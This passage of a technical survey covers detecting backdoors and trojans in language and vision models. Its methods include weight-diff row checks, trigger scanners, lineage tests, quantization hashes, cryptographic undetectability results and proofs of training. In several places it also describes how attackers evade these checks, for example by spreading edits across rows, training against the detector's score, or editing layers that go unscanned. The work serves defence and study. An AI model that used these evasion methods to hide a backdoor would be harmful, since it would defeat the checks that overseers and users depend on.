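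If the supplier claims the file is an unmodified copy of Phi-2, the defender doesn't need these statistics, because one changed entry is enough to disprove the claim. Row and spectral checks are useful when the defender expects some change and has to decide whether it is harmless. Tanveer tried these checks on three modified versions of Llama-3.2-3B.

| Change to the model | Tensors changed | Highest row z-score |
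|---|---|---|
| Backdoor edited into the weights | 3 | 20.43 |
| Backdoor trained on poisoned data | 196 | 14.64 |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 196 | 14.08 |

The check flagged all three models. A threshold of 3 is too low because a tensor with 8,192 rows would have about 11 rows above it by chance, even if the row norms followed a bell curve. A threshold of 15 would have separated the direct edit from the other two, but three models are too few to choose a threshold from. The small number of changed tensors is a better clue, although some legitimate fine-tuning also changes only a few.

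An attacker who knows about the row check can spread the edit across more rows. By the formula above, the z-score falls to 3 once the attacker changes a tenth of the rows equally, or 5,120 rows in Phi-2's embedding table. Tanveer completed nine runs with constraints meant to avoid the checks, such as a z-score limit of 2.99 or a penalty for concentrated changes, and none produced the exact target output. However, the attack had also failed on one of the models without constraints, and a different editing method might succeed. An attacker could also add noise to the other rows to hide the edit.

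### A scanner that cleared no models

Tanveer also built a scanner that compares a model's weights with a reference if one is available, but can work without one. It then tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers, looks for unusual activations, and places the candidate tokens in typical chat prompts. A separate program searches the model's replies for requests to run a program, download a file or take similar actions, without carrying them out. In one modified Llama model, the scanner found that a reserved token made the model output a request to open the calculator.

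A model is labeled "backdoored" if such a request appears, "suspicious" if the evidence is weaker, and "clean" if there is none. Tanveer reports the results for 22 files.

| Actual state | Backdoored | Suspicious | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner is useful for deciding which models to investigate first, but not which ones to admit. A company that accepted only models labeled "clean" would have rejected all 22. If it also accepted "suspicious" models, it would have admitted all 17 clean models and one backdoored model. Zeng and colleagues' audits with GPT-6 Astra had a similar problem, because Astra reached no decision on nearly every clean checkpoint.

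Clean models looked suspicious mainly because their rare and special tokens produced different activations from ordinary text. Raising the threshold might clear some of these models, but nobody knows how many backdoored ones it would also clear. Tanveer refined the scanner's rules on these same models, and several of the backdoored ones were versions of one Llama model, so detecting four out of five may overstate how well the scanner would do on new models.

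The "backdoored" label also depends on the kind of output the attacker wants. When Tanveer edited GPT-2 to produce text that didn't request an action, the scanner rated the model only "suspicious", although its weight diff had a row z-score of 16.95 and a rank-1 ratio of 1.

### When fine-tuning has changed every weight

The task is harder when the suspect is a fine-tuned version of the reference. Fine-tuning can change every weight, so the diff has no unchanged weights to make a few edited rows stand out. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method intended to read the trigger from such a diff without running the suspect model.

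Khilar trained small language models to answer questions about capital cities. The models normally gave the correct answer even if the user suggested a wrong one, but they agreed with the user when the prompt began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:". The training data also contained similar phrases that had no effect, such as "Quartz tally:", so that a method couldn't succeed just by detecting that some prefix was special. Khilar froze the embedding table, so the method had to look for the trigger in other weights.

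The defender needs the base model and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of it. One of these serves as the reference, and the others show how much clean versions normally differ. The clean versions don't have to be fine-tuned for the same task as the suspect model.

To score a token k, the defender first runs the base model on five neutral sentence openings followed by that token and records the average input x_k that reaches a given layer. For each weight matrix that reads this input, the defender multiplies the matrix's diff by x_k and measures the length of the result:

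σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x_k‖ over these matrices

A high value means that fine-tuning strongly changed how the layer responds to the token. But some tokens have high values in every fine-tuned version of the same base model. In two clean models trained for unrelated purposes, the values had a correlation of 0.78. The defender therefore calculates

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the average and standard deviation of that token's values across pairs of clean models. Five models give ten pairs.

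Suppose the word "the" has σ = 9 in the suspect model, and "ledger" has σ = 4. If σ for "the" averages 8.5 across clean models, with a standard deviation of 1, its z-score is only 0.5. If σ for "ledger" averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, its z-score is 6. "Ledger" is therefore the better candidate despite its lower σ. Khilar compared the two statistics directly in three cases, and z found a trigger token in all three, while σ found none.

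The method calculates z at several places in layers 0 to 8 and keeps each token's highest score. It then reports the top-ranked token that consists of three or more letters. In the example above, this was "ledger", out of 49,152 tokens.

### Detection margins and false alarms

Khilar fixed these rules before testing them on new triggers. The method correctly identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. It also did so for six backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left these out of the main result because the clean Qwen models were only 57% accurate on the task.

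To detect a backdoor, rather than identify its trigger, the defender compares the model's highest z-score with a threshold. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score among the clean models that were not used as the reference or to calculate μ and s.

| Model | Trigger token ranked first | Backdoored models' scores, as a multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 8 of 8 | 2.2–12.3 |
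| GPT-2-medium | 6 of 6 | 1.96–6.95 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 6 | 1.34–4.52 |

The Qwen threshold is based on a single clean model. Another clean model from the same distribution would have a 50% chance of scoring higher and causing a false alarm. With a threshold based on n such models, the chance would be 1/(n + 1), so a defender who wanted it below 5% would need at least 20. The absence of false alarms on Qwen is not informative because the model that set the threshold couldn't exceed it.

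Differences in training can cause false alarms too. Two clean models that Khilar trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Khilar then rescaled each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models before subtracting the reference. This cut false alarms from two of six clean models to none, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that test. But with only six clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 39%.

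Rescaling discards the overall size of the change, which seems to be a poor indicator of a backdoor anyway. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) compared ways of auditing fine-tuned models and found that size alone performed much worse than methods that used the pattern of the change. Unlike Khilar's method, which needs only clean examples, the paper's own method needed examples of backdoored models. Its score on the study's own measure rose from about 0.28 with one or two examples to 0.72 with 24.

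The method is much weaker against an attacker who knows about it. Khilar added the trigger's score to the training loss as a penalty, so the model learned the backdoor while keeping that score low. The method failed to identify the trigger in all eight models, although the backdoor still worked every time and clean accuracy didn't fall. The trigger still ranked first in at least one place in each model, so reporting a candidate from every place might help, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms that would cause.

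### What carries over to implants

All of Khilar's backdoors came from training on poisoned data, so the results don't show how well the method would find a trojan written directly into the weights. But the statistic doesn't depend on whether training or direct editing changed the weights, so if an attacker edited an early layer to respond to one token, that token should have a high z-score.

But an attacker who edits weights can choose which layers to change. The Lazarus attack by Zeng and colleagues changes the last MLP, which is outside the layers Khilar's method scans (0 to 8). Tanveer's Phi-2 edit changed the embedding table and output projection, which the method doesn't examine, so it would probably miss both attacks. Khilar saw a similar failure with trained backdoors. When an attacker trained only the layers after layer 12 and filled the earlier ones with harmless-looking changes,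 the method failed on all 16 models. Scanning more layers didn't solve the problem, because some of the added layers had high scores even without a backdoor.

Simply comparing the weights row by row may work better on implants. In Khilar's experiments, clean fine-tuning changed the weights by only about 0.1% of their norm. At that rate, a neuron with a norm of 0.8 would change by about 0.0008. If an attacker replaced its weights with unrelated ones of the same norm, the difference would be about √2 × 0.8 ≈ 1.1, over a thousand times as large. Edits that rewrite whole neurons, such as those in Lazarus or DFBA, should therefore stand out even among millions of small changes.

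This advantage would shrink after heavier fine-tuning. Attackers can also keep their edits small, for example by training a few neurons from their original values instead of replacing them. No published study appears to have tested whether a row check could find an implant hidden in a fine-tuned model.

### If the reference has the same trojan

If the reference already contains the trojan, subtracting its weights removes the trojan along with everything else the two models share, and the defender sees only what changed afterward. The clean fine-tuned models in Khilar's method don't help, because they come from the same base and would contain the same trojan.

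A backdoor path that is completely silent on clean inputs might still be visible in the diff, because fine-tuning on clean data doesn't change its weights (Proposition 3 of Cao and colleagues). If fine-tuning changed nearly every other neuron, a few with a difference of exactly zero would look unusual. The attacker can avoid this by making the path respond slightly to clean inputs, and weight decay would also change the path's weights. Some ordinary neurons never fire either, so an unchanged row would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove that the model has a backdoor.

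In practice, confidence in the reference has to come from its history. The reference might be an older copy that a suspected employee couldn't access, or the original publisher's signed release. But a customer of a dishonest training service may never have had a clean copy, and training one would mean repeating the work they paid for. If two downloads differ and neither has a trustworthy source, comparing them can't show which one someone edited.

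### Finding the right ancestor

The reference also has to be the model the suspect came from. Two separately trained models differ in almost every weight even if they have the same design, so the diff between them would hide any edit. But a close relative can be enough. In one of Khilar's early experiments, the trigger word "protocol" ranked first, second and first in three backdoored models when the reference was a clean fine-tuned version, and first, third and fifth when it was the base model. These ranks use the raw statistic σ, before Khilar added the comparison with clean models.

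If the supplier's account of a model's origin isn't reliable, the defender can test whether two checkpoints are related. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, do this from the weights alone. For each block of a network, they multiply the matrix that leads into its neurons by the matrix that leads out of them:

M = W_out W_in

M stays the same if someone reorders the neurons, because the rows of W_in and the columns of W_out move together. The rescaling described earlier doesn't change M either.

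Independently trained models share a strong average value along the diagonal of M, so Thakur and Khoury subtract it. They then measure how similar the remaining numbers are in the two models and average the result over all blocks. Related models score near 1 and unrelated ones near 0. In tests on small networks, the score perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantized descendants from independently trained models. It also correctly classified three descendants of LLaMA-2 and seven unrelated models with the same kind of design.

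A model's ancestry can remain detectable after a great deal of further training. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) still found a clear relationship between Llama 2 and Llemma, a version trained on another 750 billion tokens. If the weights aren't available, *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether the suspect model's outputs match those of its claimed parent more often than those of unrelated models.

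Lineage tests help to choose a reference, but they can't show that a model is free of trojans. A copy edited to add a trojan still descends from the original, so a good lineage test should identify the two as related. In Thakur and Khoury's method, M is a sum with one term per neuron, and an edit to seven neurons out of more than 12,000 would normally leave most of that sum unchanged. Their score is also symmetric, so it can't show whether the suspect came from the reference, the reference came from the suspect, or both came from a third model.

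### Reordered and merged models

Even with the right ancestor, subtracting the weights works only if each position has the same role in both files. Suppose two neurons have incoming weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and someone swaps the neurons' positions, moving their incoming and outgoing weights with them. The model behaves exactly as before, but each neuron's row in the diff of incoming weights now has a norm of √2. An attacker could shuffle the neurons in every layer this way, filling the diff with differences that hide a real edit.

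The defender can respond by matching each neuron in the suspect model with the most similar one in the reference before subtracting. An edited neuron might then stand out because nothing in the reference closely resembles it. Matching is slow for large models because the time it takes grows with the cube of the layer's width. But ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reorder neurons, so a shuffled file already gives the defender a reason to ask the supplier what happened to it.

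Merging combines the weights of two or more models. If a merged model is half A and half B, its difference from A is

½A + ½B − A = ½(B − A)

The diff therefore includes half the difference between B and A, including half of any trojan in B. A defender who has both parents and knows the merge proportions can repeat the merge and compare the results. This would reveal any edit made after the merge, but both parents still need checking.

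Changes in file format cause similar problems. Khilar had to account for GPT-2 storing its matrices with rows and columns swapped. File names also aren't always reliable. Tanveer inspected four exported versions of a model and found the same mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit tensors in each, even though one file's name referred to 8-bit rounding.

### Quantized models

Many people run quantized models, which store each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that publishers usually sign the full-precision weights, while users often download a quantized file that a third party made from them. The publisher's signature can't match that file. The third party can sign it, but that signature shows only who made the file, not whether it faithfully represents the original.

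Subtracting the original from the quantized model leaves a rounding error in nearly every weight. If the permitted values are 0.01 apart, rounding can change a weight by up to 0.005. An edit of 0.2 would be obvious, but one of 0.004, the typical size in Tanveer's Phi-2 model, would be hard to distinguish from rounding. Rounding may also damage such a small edit. After Tanveer rounded the edited Phi-2 weights to 8 bits and converted them back, the model no longer produced the exact marker word. An attacker can avoid this damage by editing the quantized file directly.

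A better check is to quantize the trusted weights again and see whether the result has the same hash as the downloaded file. This requires the same settings, the same calibration data if any was used, and some of the same details in how the quantization program was compiled. For instance, some compilers combine a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds the result once instead of twice and can change the stored weights.

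Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories for GGUF, a common format for quantized language models. None recorded enough information to repeat the quantization in this way. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data were available, so the missing information was often about the software environment.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce files from four repositories. They couldn't reproduce any of the main 4-bit files using only the published information. Once they supplied the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each tensor, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. One compiler setting also gave identical results on all the systems they tested, with almost no loss of quality. If quantizers adopted it and published their other settings, users could check these files much more easily.

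If the weights don't exactly match the reference, the defender has to decide how much difference to tolerate. Liu and Tsai could distinguish random tampering from ordinary variation between systems only if it affected more than about 0.2% of the weights. Tanveer's Phi-2 edit affected about a thousandth as many. Liu and Tsai's statistical test also did not detect a targeted edit to the embedding table.

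An exact match rules out tampering during quantization, but it doesn't show that the source weights are clean. If the full-precision weights already contain a trojan that survives rounding, quantizing them correctly will copy it into the new file, and anyone who repeats the process will get the same hash.

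## Proofs of undetectability and proofs of honest training

Every check described so far has a known or likely way around it. Hong and colleagues expect this to remain true, and several later papers prove a version of their claim for particular kinds of network. A defender who can't rely on detection could instead ask the supplier to prove how the model was made, or try to disable a trojan without finding it.

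### The comparison with a compiled program

Hong and colleagues compare an outsourced network to an outsourced program, where a customer sends a contractor a specification and receives machine code in return. Scanners can detect known malicious code, and other tools can delete code that never runs, but no automatic tool could find every new backdoor. They expect this to be true of networks too, because an attacker can change millions or billions of weights by any amount. Someone making an adversarial example has much less freedom and might be able to change only 1,024 pixels by at most 3% each. Researchers have built defenses that provably withstand such changes.

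It may still be possible to find any particular backdoor. Hong and colleagues think that for each backdoored network, some defense would detect the backdoor, but they doubt that a single defense can work against all of them.

Part of their support comes from the theory of computation. Verifying a network is NP-hard, so no known method can handle every case in a reasonable time. For recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in as inputs, no program can handle every case, even with unlimited time.

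The result for recurrent networks applies only if they can run without limit. An image classifier performs a fixed number of calculations, so in principle a program could try every input, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible 32×32 color images, far too many to try in practice.

NP-hardness is a better reason for pessimism, but it concerns the worst case, and the networks that attackers produce may not be hard to check. Ordinary pruning removes the default version of DFBA, for example. A customer could also refuse any network that is too hard to verify. Hong and colleagues point out that researchers have often been able to verify networks with a million parameters because the designers had made them easy to analyze.

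Hong and colleagues also base their claim on attackers adapting, as their experiments showed. But an attacker has to finish the model before delivering it, while the defender can test it later with methods developed since. Adapting also has drawbacks, such as a lower success rate for the handcrafted backdoor and probably conspicuously large weights for DFBA. Hong and colleagues didn't show that one implant can evade every test at once.

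It therefore doesn't follow that automatic detection must fail on the models people actually use, although failure is a reasonable prediction. A proof would have to show that a specific attack produces models that are hard to tell apart from clean ones. Cryptographers have tried to prove this.

### What "undetectable" means

The cryptographic definition uses a game. A referee flips a coin and gives the tester either a clean model, drawn at random from a stated distribution, or a backdoored one. The tester knows how the attack works but not the attacker's secret random choices, and has to guess which model it is. If the guess is right with probability p, the tester's advantage is

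|2p − 1|

A detector's advantage is its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. Random guessing gives an advantage of 0, and a perfect detector gives 1. The detector that Zeng and colleagues fitted to their own edits had a detection rate of 91.4% and a false-alarm rate of 9.7%, for an advantage of about 0.82.

A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient test approaches zero as the networks get larger. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. The definition does not set a network size at which the advantage must be small, so it gives no guarantee for a particular file. Whether a backdoor is undetectable also depends on which clean models the referee uses for comparison.

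The tester's access matters too. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) distinguishes black-box testers, who can only run the model on chosen inputs and look at the outputs, from white-box testers, who also see every weight and the training data.

### Backdoors hidden in random weights

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved the first results of this kind. Their black-box construction works for any model and uses digital signatures. The backdoor activates only if part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, and only someone with the attacker's private key can produce one. A tester can therefore try inputs for years without activating it. But someone who reads the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

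Their white-box result covers a much narrower class of networks, which have one hidden layer of fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. The attacker uses the prescribed data and training algorithm but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. For one version, detecting that pattern is as hard as the continuous learning with errors problem, which cryptographers believe has no efficient solution.

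The attacker in this result is the trainer, who picks the random weights before training starts, so someone who downloads a finished model and edits it can't use the method directly. Few networks in practical use have this design. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the 2022 work left open whether backdoors in general models can be white-box undetectable.

The backdoor may not give the attacker much advantage either. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that in the version based on learning with errors, someone who doesn't know the secret can efficiently find adversarial examples that work better than the backdoor.

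Bogdanov and colleagues extend the approach to deep networks, though the first layer must still consist of frozen random weights and compress its input. Their backdoor is a secret pattern that hardly changes the output when the attacker adds it to an input. For example, if a neuron has weights of 0.8, −0.5 and −0.3, adding 1 to all three inputs changes its sum by 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0. The attacker can therefore find two quite different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical, which is a different ability from sending any image to a target class.

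Clean networks of this type contain such patterns too, but finding one from the weights alone is believed to take too long. The attacker chooses the weights so that they know one in advance. Even a tester with unlimited computing power therefore has little chance of telling the clean and backdoored models apart. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the tester's advantage over random guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, that would be about 0.1.

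Bogdanov and colleagues explain that a 2024 construction also covers language models. It scrambles a program so thoroughly that the code reveals nothing beyond what the program computes, but the scrambling is far too slow for practical use. The clean models that the backdoored ones are compared with must also contain scrambled programs, which real clean models don't.

### Sparse Backdoor and the role of noise

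In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) claim white-box undetectability for the kinds of image classifier people use in practice. Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, modifies a trained model, so it is an implanted trojan as defined here. It works on convolutional networks and Vision Transformers, which apply the transformer design to images.

These models have an encoder, which turns an image into a list of features, followed by one or more fully connected layers that turn the features into class scores. The attack leaves the encoder unchanged. In the fully connected layers, it replaces the weights w of selected neurons with

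w + η + ξs

Here s is a secret direction of length 1, and ξ is a random number with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for each neuron. The term η is noise with standard deviation τ, added independently to every weight.

The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image that changes each pixel by at most 24 of its 255 levels. The attacker optimizes it to push the encoder's features along s. If the trigger moves the features by 5s, a class with ξ = 2 gains 10 points and a class with ξ = −1 loses 5. In the last layer, the attacker gives the largest ξ to the target class.

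The noise η provides a clean model for comparison and doesn't help the backdoor work. A pretrained network is a single set of weights, not a random draw, so it has no natural distribution of clean versions. Choudhary and colleagues create one by adding only the noise, giving each selected neuron the weights w + η. They then have to prove that these noisy models are clean and that no efficient test can tell them apart from backdoored ones.

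The margin condition is used to show that the noisy models are clean. It requires the original model's top class to lead the runner-up by at least some amount γ on almost all inputs. If the noise changes every score by less than γ/2, the top class stays the same. For example, if the top class leads by 5 points and no score changes by more than 2, it still leads by at least 1. In the experiments, the noisy and original models agreed on 97.2% to nearly 100% of test images.

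To show that the models are hard to tell apart, the proof uses a statistical problem called Sparse PCA. Suppose a tester knows the original weights and subtracts them. In a noisy clean model, each changed neuron then leaves pure noise. In a backdoored model, the differences also vary more along s. In the basic version, s has only k nonzero entries, and the tester doesn't know where they are. Let d be the number of weights per neuron and t the number of changed neurons. Researchers believe that no efficient method can detect the extra variation if

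θ = σ²/τ²

is small compared with k√(log d / t). This belief rests on another unproven conjecture, about how hard it is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network.

### Do the experiments match the theorem?

Choudhary and colleagues tested nine combinations of network and dataset, with ten runs of each. They also fine-tuned the fully connected layers for 20 epochs on a set of clean images about 1% the size of the training set.

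| Dataset and network | Accuracy before editing | Accuracy after editing | Attack success rate | Success rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| SVHN, small convolutional | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
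| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| SVHN, Vision Transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GTSRB, small convolutional | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| GTSRB, Vision Transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

The loss of accuracy is a problem for the claim of undetectability because measuring accuracy is an efficient test. Adding only the noise lowers accuracy by at most 0.24 points, while the full attack lowers it by up to 9.1. For ResNet-18 on SVHN, the noise-only models average 94.3% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the backdoored ones average 85.2% with a standard deviation of 5.2. If both followed bell curves, a threshold of 93% would catch about 93% of the backdoored models and almost never flag a noise-only one. Under the theorem, no efficient test should have a large advantage in telling the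 two apart, so at this size either the theorem's conditions don't hold or its guarantee hasn't taken effect.

The attack settings suggest why. For ResNet-18, d is 512, k is 22 and θ is at least 419 times k, or about 9,200. With ten changed neurons, the hardness assumption requires θ to be small compared with 22 × √(ln 512 / 10) ≈ 17, but θ is more than 500 times as large. Choudhary and colleagues argue that θ doesn't grow faster than k in their experiments. That is compatible with the theorem's requirement as networks keep getting larger, but it doesn't make detection hard in a network with 512 features.

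The experiments also differ from the proof in that they all use a direction s that the attacker derives from how the encoder responds to optimized triggers. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this direction is just as hard to detect because it is still sparse in a different coordinate system. However, a defender has the same encoder and could optimize triggers too, which might narrow down the possible directions.

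They also ran three detectors that search for triggers: Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN. The average advantage was 0.12, which they describe as close to random guessing. The detectors may be even closer to guessing than that, because the measure ignores the sign of the difference between the rates at which a detector flags backdoored and clean models. On SVHN, for example, Neural Cleanse flagged one of ten backdoored convolutional networks and three of ten clean ones, which counts as an advantage of 0.20. A detector that flagged every model with a 30% chance would average about 0.16. UNICORN did better in two of the nine settings, with an advantage of 0.50. These results show that trigger searches struggle with Sparse Backdoor, but not that every efficient test would.

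### What the original weights reveal

A defender who has the original model can see that someone changed the fully connected layers. But according to the theorem, if the hardness assumption holds, they can't tell whether the change is malicious. The noisy clean model also differs from the original, and knowing the original weights doesn't help to distinguish it from the backdoored one.

With the published settings, a defender who has the original weights could probably detect the backdoor. In a backdoored ResNet-18, each changed neuron's weights differ from the originals by noise with an average squared length of 512τ², plus a backdoor contribution along s with an average squared length of at least 9,200τ². About 95% of the squared difference would therefore lie along a single direction. With noise alone, the strongest direction in ten neurons would account for only about 13%. The rank-1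 check that Tanveer used on Phi-2 should easily detect this. Choudhary and colleagues report no such test, so this is a prediction from their settings. An attacker could reduce σ to hide the pattern, but this would also weaken the backdoor.

Even if the theorem did apply, a defender might not need to prove malice, because they can restore the original weights. A defender who lacks those weights but has enough clean data could replace the fully connected layers with new ones trained on top of the untouched encoder, which would remove every weight the attacker changed.

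Undetectability matters most when the supplier had a legitimate reason to change the model, such as fine-tuning it for a customer. The customer could then ask the supplier to prove that honest training produced the change.

### Repeating parts of the training

In 2022, Hong and colleagues similarly suggested that a customer could require proof that the supplier trained a network exactly as prescribed, instead of trying to find backdoors in an arbitrary network. A sound proof rules out editing the weights after training, even if the customer doesn't know what the trojan looks like, because the prescribed training would not produce the edited weights.

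In proof of learning, a method from 2021, the trainer records the data, code, settings and intermediate checkpoints. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the weights. The weights won't match exactly, because graphics processors often add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding. The verifier therefore has to accept small differences, so small edits to the weights could also pass.

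Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pots* that these methods require too much computation for language models and are ineffective against small changes to the weights. Their alternative, Proof-of-Training-Steps (PoTS), checks individual steps during training. It is designed for cases such as a team supervisor checking a developer's work.

The developer performs one training step and gives the auditor the new weights, the batch of data and all the settings. The auditor starts from the same earlier checkpoint and repeats the step, but updates only the last layer or last few layers and freezes the rest. If the distance between the auditor's weights and the developer's exceeds a threshold, the auditor rejects the step. For a single step, freezing the earlier layers doesn't affect the result for the last ones, because the gradient depends on the weights before the update. Over several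 steps, the developer's earlier layers change while the auditor's stay frozen, so the comparison becomes less reliable.

Seddik and colleagues tested PoTS on four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The developer claimed to have used a clean batch but had secretly poisoned some of it. For most models, the distance in the last layer clearly increased when 10% of the batch was poisoned. Llama-3.2-1B showed a clear increase only at 50%, although checking a few more layers made the method more sensitive. After a single step with 10% of the batch poisoned, a trigger made the models refuse harmless requests 16% to 56% of the time. When the developer also hid three extra poisoned steps, the distance was more than three times that for a single poisoned step.

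Checking a training step took as little as a third of the time of the step itself. Seddik and colleagues report distances, but not how often a given threshold misses an attack or rejects an honest step. They base the threshold on the distances between honest runs, and the false-alarm rate depends on where they set it. If the threshold rejected 1% of honest steps, checking 10,000 honest steps would produce about 100 false alarms.

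PoTS also requires the developer and the auditor to have identical hardware, and it doesn't work well with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. Seddik and colleagues haven't tested it on large models or on pretraining.

PoTS leaves a larger gap for direct edits. The auditor compares only the layers they retrained, so an edit to any other layer would pass, and the next check would start from the edited checkpoint. An auditor who checked only the output layer would miss the Lazarus attack, which edits the last MLP, but one who also checked the last transformer layer should catch it. An attacker could also edit the model after the final check, so the customer needs to compare the delivered file's hash with that of the last approved checkpoint. If the auditor doesn't notice that a batch they were given is poisoned, the step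 will match perfectly.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

PoTS requires the trainer to reveal the data and the weights, but a zero-knowledge proof does not. The trainer first publishes a commitment, which acts as a fingerprint that fixes the weights and data without revealing them. A program then produces a short proof that the committed weights result from the declared training, and anyone can check this proof without repeating the training. Producing a false proof that passes the check is practically impossible.

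The difficulty is that the proof takes a lot of computation to produce. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that most early work dealt with simple models such as decision trees. It reports that when a system called VeriML was used on a small digit classifier, the computation took 1.5 seconds, producing the proof took 16.7 seconds and checking it took 1.2 seconds. Checking the proof was therefore only 0.3 seconds faster than doing the computation.

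*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the computation needed by proving only LoRA updates. In its smaller setting, each training step takes about 16.8 seconds to prove and 7.6 milliseconds to check. Proving 10,000 steps takes about 47 hours, but the customer can check the combined proof in 0.13 seconds. The proof covers only the fine-tuning, so if the base model already contains a trojan, an honest LoRA run can leave it in place.

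VeriML saves work by proving only randomly chosen parts of the training. This sampling is more effective against poisoned training than against direct editing. Suppose the verifier checks 10% of the steps. An attacker who tampers with 30 steps escapes with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. An attacker who edits the weights between two honest steps has to falsify only one step, and escapes 90% of the time. The verifier should therefore always check that the last steps lead to the delivered weights, although an attacker could still make the edit earlier.

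*zkLLMPoT* (2026) states a guarantee that a trainer can't substitute other weights, change the declared architecture or claim a score that the committed model doesn't achieve on a public set of texts. The guarantee applies to the result of training and doesn't cover every step of the training. A model with an implanted trojan could achieve the same score, since the trojan hardly affects ordinary text.

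Even a proof that every training step was carried out as declared doesn't rule out a backdoor. The declared data may contain poisoned examples, and a model trained honestly on them will learn the backdoor. The trainer may also choose the random numbers, and the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues require no other control. A proof that allowed any starting weights would therefore certify a model with either backdoor. To prevent this, the customer could supply the random seed after the trainer has committed to the code and data.

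Hong and colleagues also considered designing networks so that people can understand every connection. They were skeptical, because a connection with a useful purpose can also have a malicious one. And if people could understand a network in that much detail, they could write an ordinary program instead.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor even if nobody can detect it. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it doesn't matter how the attacker hid the backdoor in the weights. The method relies on structure in the correct answers, which the attacker can't change.

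Suppose the correct answer for a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) is 3x₁ + 2x₂. A backdoored model answers correctly except on (7, 4), where it outputs 100 instead of 29. A defender who wants the answer for (7, 4) picks a random pair, say (50, −20), and adds it to (7, 4) to get (57, −16). The model outputs 139 for the sum and 110 for the random pair. Subtracting gives 139 − 110 = 29, so the defender gets the correct answer without running the model on the input that triggers the backdoor.

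The random pair has to come from a wide enough range that the sum looks random too. If the model is wrong on at most 1% of such inputs, both answers are correct at least 98% of the time. The defender can repeat the process with other random pairs and take the most common result.

The method therefore requires the model to be accurate on most random inputs and the correct answers to follow a suitable rule. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a defender can correct one input at a time if the answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. They also showed how to remove all backdoors from a model if the answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, in which a few simple wave-like patterns account for much of the variation.

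Choudhary and colleagues recommend this line of work as an alternative to detection, but it doesn't yet offer a defense for their own image classifiers, because no known formula gives the label of a stop-sign photograph from the labels of random images.
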